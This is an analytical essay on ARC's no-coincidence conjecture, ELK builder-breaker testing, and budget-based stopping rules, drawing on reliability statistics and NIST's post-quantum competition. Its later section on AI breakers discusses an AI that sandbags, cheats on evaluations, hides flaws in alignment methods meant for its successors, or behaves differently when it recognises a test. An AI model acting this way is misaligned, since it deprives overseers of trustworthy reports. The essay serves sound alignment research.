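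Nobody appears to have published a proof or refutation of the conjecture by October 2026. ARC had not worked on it directly for some time before publishing it. One of ARC's researchers chose the 99% figure partly to keep the claim bold, and acknowledged that many theoretical computer scientists think the conjecture is false.

There has been some progress related to the conjecture. *Wide Neural Networks as a Baseline for the Computational No-Coincidence Conjecture* (Dunbar and Aaronson, 2025) reports that Gay and colleagues proved in 2025 that the outputs of random reversible circuits are nearly independent. Their result supports the calculation that makes the property so surprising.

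*Amplifying the Computational No-Coincidence Conjecture* shows that, with one extra assumption, the conjecture implies a stronger version of itself. The assumption is roughly that you can translate other problems into this one without always producing circuits that already look suspicious. The 99% could then be as close as you like to the share of random circuits that lack the property, but the verifier might take exponentially longer as its permitted error shrinks. The author leans towards thinking the conjecture is false. ARC's researchers found the stronger version plausible if the verifier is allowed that extra time, and said this wouldn't much reduce their confidence in the original. They weren't convinced of the extra assumption.

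The same post explains why a refutation would be hard to find. If NP = coNP, a perfect verifier would exist and the conjecture would hold. Refuting the conjecture would therefore prove that NP ≠ coNP. This would also prove that P ≠ NP, which is one of the most famous open problems in mathematics.

The conjecture may also be impossible to prove. The Alignment Research Center (ARC) thinks that if it is true, it is probably independent of ZFC, the standard axioms of mathematics. Nobody may ever be able to rule out that some circuit has the property by chance, even though that is extremely unlikely. ARC still thinks people could find a particular verifier that probably works. They would have to decide whether to trust it without a proof, based on other evidence, much as they now do with alignment proposals.

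AI systems have become much better at open mathematical problems, but none seems to have publicly attempted this one. Smithsonian Magazine's *A.I. Disproves a Decades-Old Mathematical Idea* (2026) reports that in July a mathematician working with an AI model disproved the Jacobian conjecture, a claim about when a system of polynomials can be reversed. UC Santa Barbara's *An Open Quantum Encryption Problem, Solved Twice in One Day* (2026) describes two AI-assisted proofs of the same result in cryptography, neither of which had been peer reviewed.

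The Jacobian result was an explicit formula, so other mathematicians could check it directly. Nobody is likely to refute ARC's conjecture that way. One reader argued that nobody could refute it by exhibiting a family of circuits, because the proof that those circuits had the property would itself serve as their explanation. Neyman agreed that this seems to rule out an explicit counterexample, but pointed out that somebody could still prove that every verifier misses some circuit without identifying it.

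### What an answer would settle

Dunbar and Aaronson think that if the conjecture is true and an accurate verifier exists, this would be evidence that rare behaviours leave structure people can detect. They would take a refutation as evidence that inscrutable circuits can be common and that we should expect to find them inside AI models.

The second inference seems too strong. The conjecture covers every circuit with the property, so one unexplainable circuit of each size could be enough to refute it. Exceptions that rare might never appear in a trained network. A refutation would be more worrying if it showed that a large share of circuits with the property had no explanation, or that an ordinary search for such circuits tended to find the unexplainable ones.

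ARC says that a refutation might still make it lose faith in the idea that neural networks are explainable in its sense, and move to a new research direction. This is an advantage over the informal game, because ARC has said in advance which result could change its mind. It makes an exception for a statement that is false for some accidental reason, though it considers this less likely than the statement being true for an unsatisfying reason.

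Even if the conjecture were proved, the advice string could make $V$ accept without describing the circuit's structure in any natural sense. The conjecture also doesn't refer to honesty, human concepts, or what a model knows, so a proof would leave the human simulator just as serious a counterexample to the baseline strategy.

### From random circuits to trained networks

Dunbar and Aaronson have tried to bring the conjecture closer to AI by replacing circuits with neural networks that have random weights. This works only if the outputs for different inputs are nearly independent, which depends on the activation function, the simple function each neuron applies. They find that very wide networks behave this way exactly when the activation function is nonlinear and averages zero over a standard bell curve. Their result relies on an approximation that ignores some small effects of finite width.

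The popular ReLU function, which replaces negative numbers with zero, fails this test because its average is positive. Subtracting about 0.4 from it fixes the problem. Suppose the network's values for two inputs start with a correlation of 0.5. Their formula then gives:

| Further layers | ReLU | Shifted ReLU |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0.50 | 0.50 |
| 1 | 0.61 | 0.43 |
| 2 | 0.68 | 0.36 |
| 3 | 0.74 | 0.29 |

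A deep enough network with ordinary ReLU gives almost the same output for every input, so a property shared by all its outputs is unsurprising. With the shifted version, the correlation between outputs fades away.

Dunbar and Aaronson's conjecture for networks with $n$ inputs and $n$ outputs is that an explanation exists whenever no input made up of +1s and −1s produces an all-negative output. As written, it seems to need a repair. With $n = 10$ there are 1,024 such inputs, each with a 1 in 1,024 chance of producing an all-negative output, so a random network should have one on average. If the outputs are nearly independent, about 37% of random networks have none. The verifier would have to accept all of these, but it is allowed to accept only 1% of random networks. Using half as many outputs would make the property rare again, because the expected number of all-negative outputs would rise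 to 32. The slip is easy to fix and doesn't count against the idea, but it shows that a formal statement can look sensible and still fail to capture what was intended. Dunbar and Aaronson say they are agnostic about whether their conjecture is true.

Training also changes what needs explaining. A trained network is surprising because its average loss is low, which people can measure by testing it on a sample of inputs. For its conjecture, ARC had to choose a property that sampling can't detect, because otherwise the verifier wouldn't need an explanation. A closer match would be a trained network that never does something terrible on any input, but nobody has stated a convincing version of the conjecture for that case.

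The Alignment Research Center's (ARC's) newer matching sampling principle applies to trained networks, but it is only partly formal. In the first version, an explanation could state the network's average output, and the estimator could copy it. ARC fixed this by giving the network a second, randomly chosen input and asking for a good estimate of the average output for each value of that input. A short explanation can't list all of those averages.

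The principle also requires the estimator to be "mechanistic", which ARC can't define. ARC's rule of thumb is never to assume that behaviour you haven't seen resembles behaviour you have. Suppose a network takes ten-bit inputs, you have a simple argument for expecting its average output to be 0, and it outputs 1 on each of the 100 inputs you try. Sampling gives an estimate of 1, but a mechanistic estimator gives 100/1,024, or about 0.1, until somebody explains why the other inputs should behave the same way. The summary of *Low probability estimation*, a talk on this work, presents the principle as a possible formal definition of mechanistic interpretability. It can't be one yet, because it depends on the word "mechanistic", which ARC's researchers apply by judgment.

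Both statements also leave open whether anyone could find the explanations. Canetti, Chamon and colleagues explore scrambling a circuit through many small random changes that preserve its behaviour. If somebody scrambled the circuit that flips every bit in this way, its structure might be impossible to recover in practice. The original circuit and a record of the changes could still be a short explanation, so the conjecture could be true but useless to someone who had only the scrambled version.

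The Alignment Research Center (ARC) proposes recording a network's structure while training creates it. One version of the matching sampling principle requires an explanation that takes about as long to find as the network took to train, which would roughly double the total time. But ARC is still unsure what form the record should take. One idea is a series of programs that could each recreate the network, with longer programs running faster.

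## Should the search stop at a budget?

Without a formal definition of success, players have to decide when to stop looking for failure stories. Under the exhaustion rule, they stop when they feel they have tried hard enough. Under a budget rule, they fix an amount of time, money or attempts in advance, and count the proposal as successful if nobody has broken it by the time the budget runs out.

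The rules are closer than they look, because "despite trying hard" already contains a budget that nobody has stated. Suppose Christiano's "some years" of failed attempts meant three researchers working 220 days a year for two years, and a serious attempt took ten days. They would make 132 attempts. Writing that number down wouldn't shorten the search, but it would let other people ask whether 132 was enough. (The Alignment Research Center's prize deadline of 15 February 2022 wasn't a budget of this kind, because it limited the builders.)

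### What a run of failures shows

Let $p$ be the chance that one attempt produces a counterexample. If the attempts are independent and $p$ stays the same, the chance that $n$ attempts all fail is $(1-p)^n$. To find the largest $p$ that is still reasonably compatible with such a run, set this chance to 5%:

$$(1-p)^n = 0.05, \quad \text{so} \quad n\ln(1-p) \approx -3.$$

When $p$ is small, $\ln(1-p)$ is close to $-p$, which gives

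$$p \approx \frac{3}{n}.$$

The rule of three puts the 95% upper bound on $p$, the chance that an attempt succeeds, at about $3/n$ after $n$ failed attempts. The bound is about 5% after 60 failures and about 2.3% after 132. If $p$ were above 5%, a run of 60 failures would happen less than one time in twenty. The Good–Turing estimate would be zero in both cases, since nobody has found anything, and the bound shows how far above zero the true rate could plausibly be.

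*Probability of adverse events that have not yet occurred* (Eypasch, Lefering and colleagues, 1995) recommended the rule to surgeons, some of whom were claiming zero deaths in their endoscopic operations. A surgeon who has lost none of 100 patients can rule out only a death rate above about 3%.

The surgeon's $p$ is the risk to the next patient, whereas a breaker's $p$, like the Good–Turing estimate, measures how easy a flaw is to find, not how likely the proposal is to have one.

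Players also have to agree on which attempts failed. When the contest ended, at least one entrant and reviewer still disagreed about a counterexample. If one of the 60 attempts ended in such a disagreement and the players counted it as a find, the upper bound would rise from 5% to about 8%.

### When is another attempt worth making?

A budget doesn't have to be arbitrary. If finding a flaw is worth $V$ and an attempt costs $c$, players should continue while

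$$pV > c.$$

Suppose an attempt to find a flaw takes 10 researcher-days and finding one is worth 1,000, perhaps because finding it on paper would save a team from building the method. Another attempt is then worth making only if it has more than a 1% chance of success. By the rule of three, it takes about 300 failed attempts to establish that the chance is below 1%.

But those attempts would cost 3,000 researcher-days, three times what the flaw is worth. The trouble is that the rule of three gives a cautious upper limit, while the cost rule needs a best estimate. *The Role of Informative Priors in Zero Numerator Problems* warns that 95% upper bounds may backfire in this way when people use them in decisions, and recommends being "candid" instead of conservative. It also warns that different ways of representing ignorance can give conflicting advice, as they do here:

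| What the players use for $p$ | Value after $n$ failures | Attempts to reach 1% | Researcher-days |
|---|---|---|---|
| 95% upper bound | $3/n$ | 300 | 3,000 |
| Best estimate, if all rates seemed equally likely at first | $1/(n+2)$ | 98 | 980 |
| Best estimate, if rates near 0% and 100% seemed likelier at first | $1/(2n+2)$ | 49 | 490 |

Players aren't ignorant, though, because breakers have found a problem with nearly every concrete ELK strategy so far. That is a reason to start with a higher estimate of $p$ and search for longer than the last two rows suggest.

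The value of finding a flaw matters even more than the choice of estimate. A value of 1,000 researcher-days makes sense if the worst outcome is wasted engineering. If people would rely on the method to control a powerful AI, even a million might be too low. At a million, players should continue until $p$ falls below 0.001%, and the rule of three would require 300,000 failed attempts.

### Why testing runs out

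Engineers have faced the same problem with aircraft software. *Validation of Ultra-High Dependability for Software-based Systems* (Littlewood and Strigini, 1993) discusses a requirement that critical systems on civil aircraft have less than one catastrophic failure per billion hours. Even at that rate, a fleet of 1,000 aircraft would have about a 10% chance of at least one such failure over 30 years.

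They ask how much testing could show that a program is this reliable. If it has run for $t_0$ hours without failing, and you had no opinion about it beforehand, the chance that it will run for another $t$ hours is

$$\frac{t_0}{t_0 + t}.$$

A system that has run for some time without failure has an even chance of lasting as long again. To have an even chance of a billion more hours without failure, you would need to have seen a billion already, which is about 114,000 years. If you can test for only 1,000 hours and want an even chance of a million more without failure, nearly all your confidence has to come from what you believed before the test.

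Debugging also has diminishing returns, because common faults tend to show up first. In one command and control system, the total running time up to the 130th failure was nearly 12 times the time up to the 40th, though the average time between failures was less than four times as long. Searching for failure stories probably has diminishing returns too, with early breakers finding the easy stories and later ones spending much longer on each.

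A repair can also introduce a new fault. Littlewood and Strigini argue that the only way to become confident in a fix seems to be running the program for a long time afterwards. Likewise, when a builder changes a proposal to answer a counterexample, breakers have made few or no attempts on the new version, so most of the attempts on the old version shouldn't count toward it.

The rule of three also requires independent trials with a constant probability, as O'Reilly's *Case Summary* explains. Independence is hard to get even when people work separately. Engineers have had several teams write the same program, hoping they would make different mistakes. Littlewood and Strigini report that this helps, but much less than it would if the versions failed independently. Some inputs are difficult for every team, so when one version fails on an input, the others are more likely to fail on it too.

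A flaw that one breaker misses will often be hard for others to find, especially if they have all read the same report. In an extreme case, 60 attempts might come from six groups of ten people, with everyone in a group thinking of the same things. The 60 attempts would then count as only six independent ones, and the upper bound would rise from 5% to 39%.

Littlewood and Strigini considered whether proofs, good working methods and a record of past successes could establish ultra-high reliability for complex software. They concluded that such evidence helps a little but isn't enough. They suggested, among other things, designing the surrounding system so that the software doesn't need to be that reliable. British nuclear guidelines, for example, didn't let anyone assume that safety-critical software would fail less than once in 10,000 demands, so plants also needed separate safety mechanisms.

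### A competition with deadlines

The US National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST) has spent about a decade running a public search of this kind. It wants encryption and digital signature schemes that will withstand quantum computers, and it invites cryptographers everywhere to attack the candidates. Alagic, Apon and colleagues (2022), in *Status Report on the Third Round of the NIST Post-Quantum Cryptography Standardization*, give the timetable:

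| Date | Stage | Candidates |
|---|---|---|
| November 2017 | Submissions close | 82 |
| December 2017 | First round | 69 |
| January 2019 | Second round | 26 |
| July 2020 | Third round | 15 |
| July 2022 | NIST announces its choices | 4 chosen, 4 sent to a fourth round |

The 15 third-round candidates had survived more than two and a half years of public review. Within about two more years, researchers found devastating attacks on three of them: GeMSS, Rainbow and SIKE. That is 20%, but the three cases are not independent, because GeMSS and Rainbow were related designs damaged by similar techniques.

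Rainbow, a signature scheme from 2005, was one of NIST's three signature finalists. Attacks published during the third round had already removed 20 to 55 bits of its security, and losing even 20 bits makes an attack about a million times easier. In February 2022, Beullens's *Breaking Rainbow Takes a Weekend on a Laptop* showed how to recover a secret key from the second-round version, at the lowest security level, in 53 hours on average on a standard laptop. NIST dropped Rainbow after this attack. *Breaking A (Crypto) Rainbow* (2022), a blog post on the result, called it surprising that nobody had investigated the attack before.

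SIKE was a method for agreeing on a secret key, based on SIDH, a 2011 protocol. On 5 July 2022, NIST advanced it to the fourth round. Alagic and colleagues wrote that it "seems promising but needs further study", because it was still relatively new. Its designers had announced cash prizes for practical attacks.

The break came 25 days later, on 30 July, when Doge Protocol, a user of NIST's public forum, shared a paper by two Belgian researchers. *An Efficient Key Recovery Attack on SIDH* (Castryck and Decru, 2023) presents the attack, which broke the lowest security level in about an hour on a single processor core. *Castryck-Decru attack on SIKE SIDH* (Sutherland, 2022) reports that the attack took under five minutes to solve a $50,000 challenge set by Microsoft, and about 2, 8 and 20 hours to break the three higher levels.

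The weak spot was already partly known. SIDH publishes some extra information about its secret calculation, and NIST's report had described several attacks that used this information, while noting that none directly affected SIKE. Castryck and Decru used the same information and a theorem from another area of mathematics. Any search whose budget ran out on 5 July 2022 would have passed SIKE. By the end of the month, anyone could break it by running the published code, so the chance that an attempt would succeed had gone from apparently tiny to nearly 100%.

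NIST avoided standardising SIKE because it didn't accept schemes just for having survived attacks so far, and it kept younger schemes under review for longer. It chose SPHINCS+ partly as a fallback, because the scheme relies on different assumptions from the other signatures. Even SPHINCS+ had a flaw in its security argument, which researchers found and its supporters corrected during the third round.

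NIST published its first three standards in August 2024. It had started a new search for signature schemes in September 2022, to avoid depending too heavily on one kind of mathematics. Quantum Computing Report's *NIST Advances Nine Post-Quantum Digital Signature Candidates to Third Evaluation Round* says nine candidates advanced to the third round in May 2026, after 18 months of second-round review.

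This is harder to copy in builder-breaker research than it looks. An attack on SIKE is a program that anyone can run, so nobody has to judge whether it is plausible. Cryptographers also benefit when a flaw is hard to find, because an attacker has to find it before using it. But training could produce a human simulator even if no breaker had thought of one. The same number of failed attacks is therefore weaker evidence for an alignment method than for a cipher.

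### When the breaker is an AI

AI systems could reduce the human effort each attempt takes so much that a budget set in human effort would hardly limit the search. If an attempt took 0.01 researcher-days instead of 10, players could make 60 attempts with less than a day's work.

The cost rule shows what they should do instead. If players use the rule of three for $p$, they need $n = 3V/c$ failed attempts, which cost

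$$nc = 3V$$

in total. The cost of an attempt cancels out. With a flaw worth 1,000 researcher-days, the budget is still 3,000, but it now buys 300,000 attempts instead of 300. Cheap search is a reason to demand a much lower upper bound for the same money, and to set budgets by cost instead of by number of attempts.

These figures leave out the time needed to check the results. Suppose one AI attempt in ten produces a story that sounds convincing, and a person needs a day to judge it. Each attempt then takes 0.11 researcher-days on average, so the budget covers only about 27,000 attempts. People would spend about 2,700 of the 3,000 days reading stories, nearly all of them wrong.

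The 300,000 attempts would also be far from independent if they all came from one model, which may have the same blind spots every time. Using several models would help, but developers train them on much of the same text.

Joe Carlsmith, a philosopher who writes about AI risk, argues in an essay on automating alignment research that conceptual work is especially hard to evaluate. People can check much other research with experiments or formal methods, but they mostly have to judge conceptual work by thinking about it, and they already disagree about which existing alignment research is good. You may have good evidence that a human colleague is trying to do good work, but an AI might tell people what they want to hear, cheat on the evaluation, or deliberately hold back.

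Carlsmith is writing about alignment research in general, but his worry is especially serious for a budget rule because the rule counts failed attempts to break a proposal. When an AI breaks a proposal, people can examine its story of how the proposal fails, but when it reports that it found nothing, they can't tell whether it searched well, searched badly, or found a flaw and hid it. A misaligned AI would have an obvious motive to hide a flaw in a method meant to align its successors.

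Players could test an AI breaker by mixing in proposals with known flaws. The flaws would have to be unpublished, because a model may have read the ELK report and its counterexamples during training. Suppose the AI finds 30 out of 100 planted flaws. If you thought a new proposal had a 50% chance of being flawed in a similar way, one report of "nothing found" should lower that only to

$$\frac{0.5 \times 0.7}{0.5 \times 0.7 + 0.5} \approx 41\%.$$

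More reports would lower it further, but only if they came from attempts that could have found something different. An AI that recognised the planted flaws as a test might also search harder for them than for real flaws.

AI breakers should be easier to trust where somebody can check their successes mechanically, as with the recent AI-assisted counterexample to the Jacobian conjecture. Carlsmith is most hopeful about automating research that people can evaluate with experiments or formal methods, and he expects that work to help evaluate the rest. For ELK, AI breakers could start with precise toy cases like the Game of Life example, where a program could check which reporter gets the lower loss.

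### A definite verdict

The strongest argument for the exhaustion rule is that players want a proposal with no plausible failure story, and 300 failed attempts to find such a story don't establish that none exists. A fixed budget also gives builders an incentive to reach the end of it, which they could do by recruiting weak breakers or keeping the proposal vague.

But people who use the exhaustion rule also stop at some point, probably when they run out of ideas or want to start building. Their verdict, like one under a budget rule, depends on how much effort they spent, but nobody else knows how much that was. Setting the budget before the search starts at least keeps people who are tired of looking from deciding when to stop. A budget therefore seems the better stopping rule, even though the exhaustion rule describes the goal better.

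The right budget depends on what decision the result will inform. A few hundred varied attempts might be plenty for deciding whether to try a method on a small model, where a failure would do little harm and be informative. They would be far too few for deciding whether to rely on the method for an AI that people couldn't correct afterwards, and Littlewood and Strigini's arithmetic suggests that no feasible number would be enough on its own. A pass should also stop counting when much stronger breakers become available, since the earlier breakers' failure to find a flaw is weak evidence of what the new ones could find.
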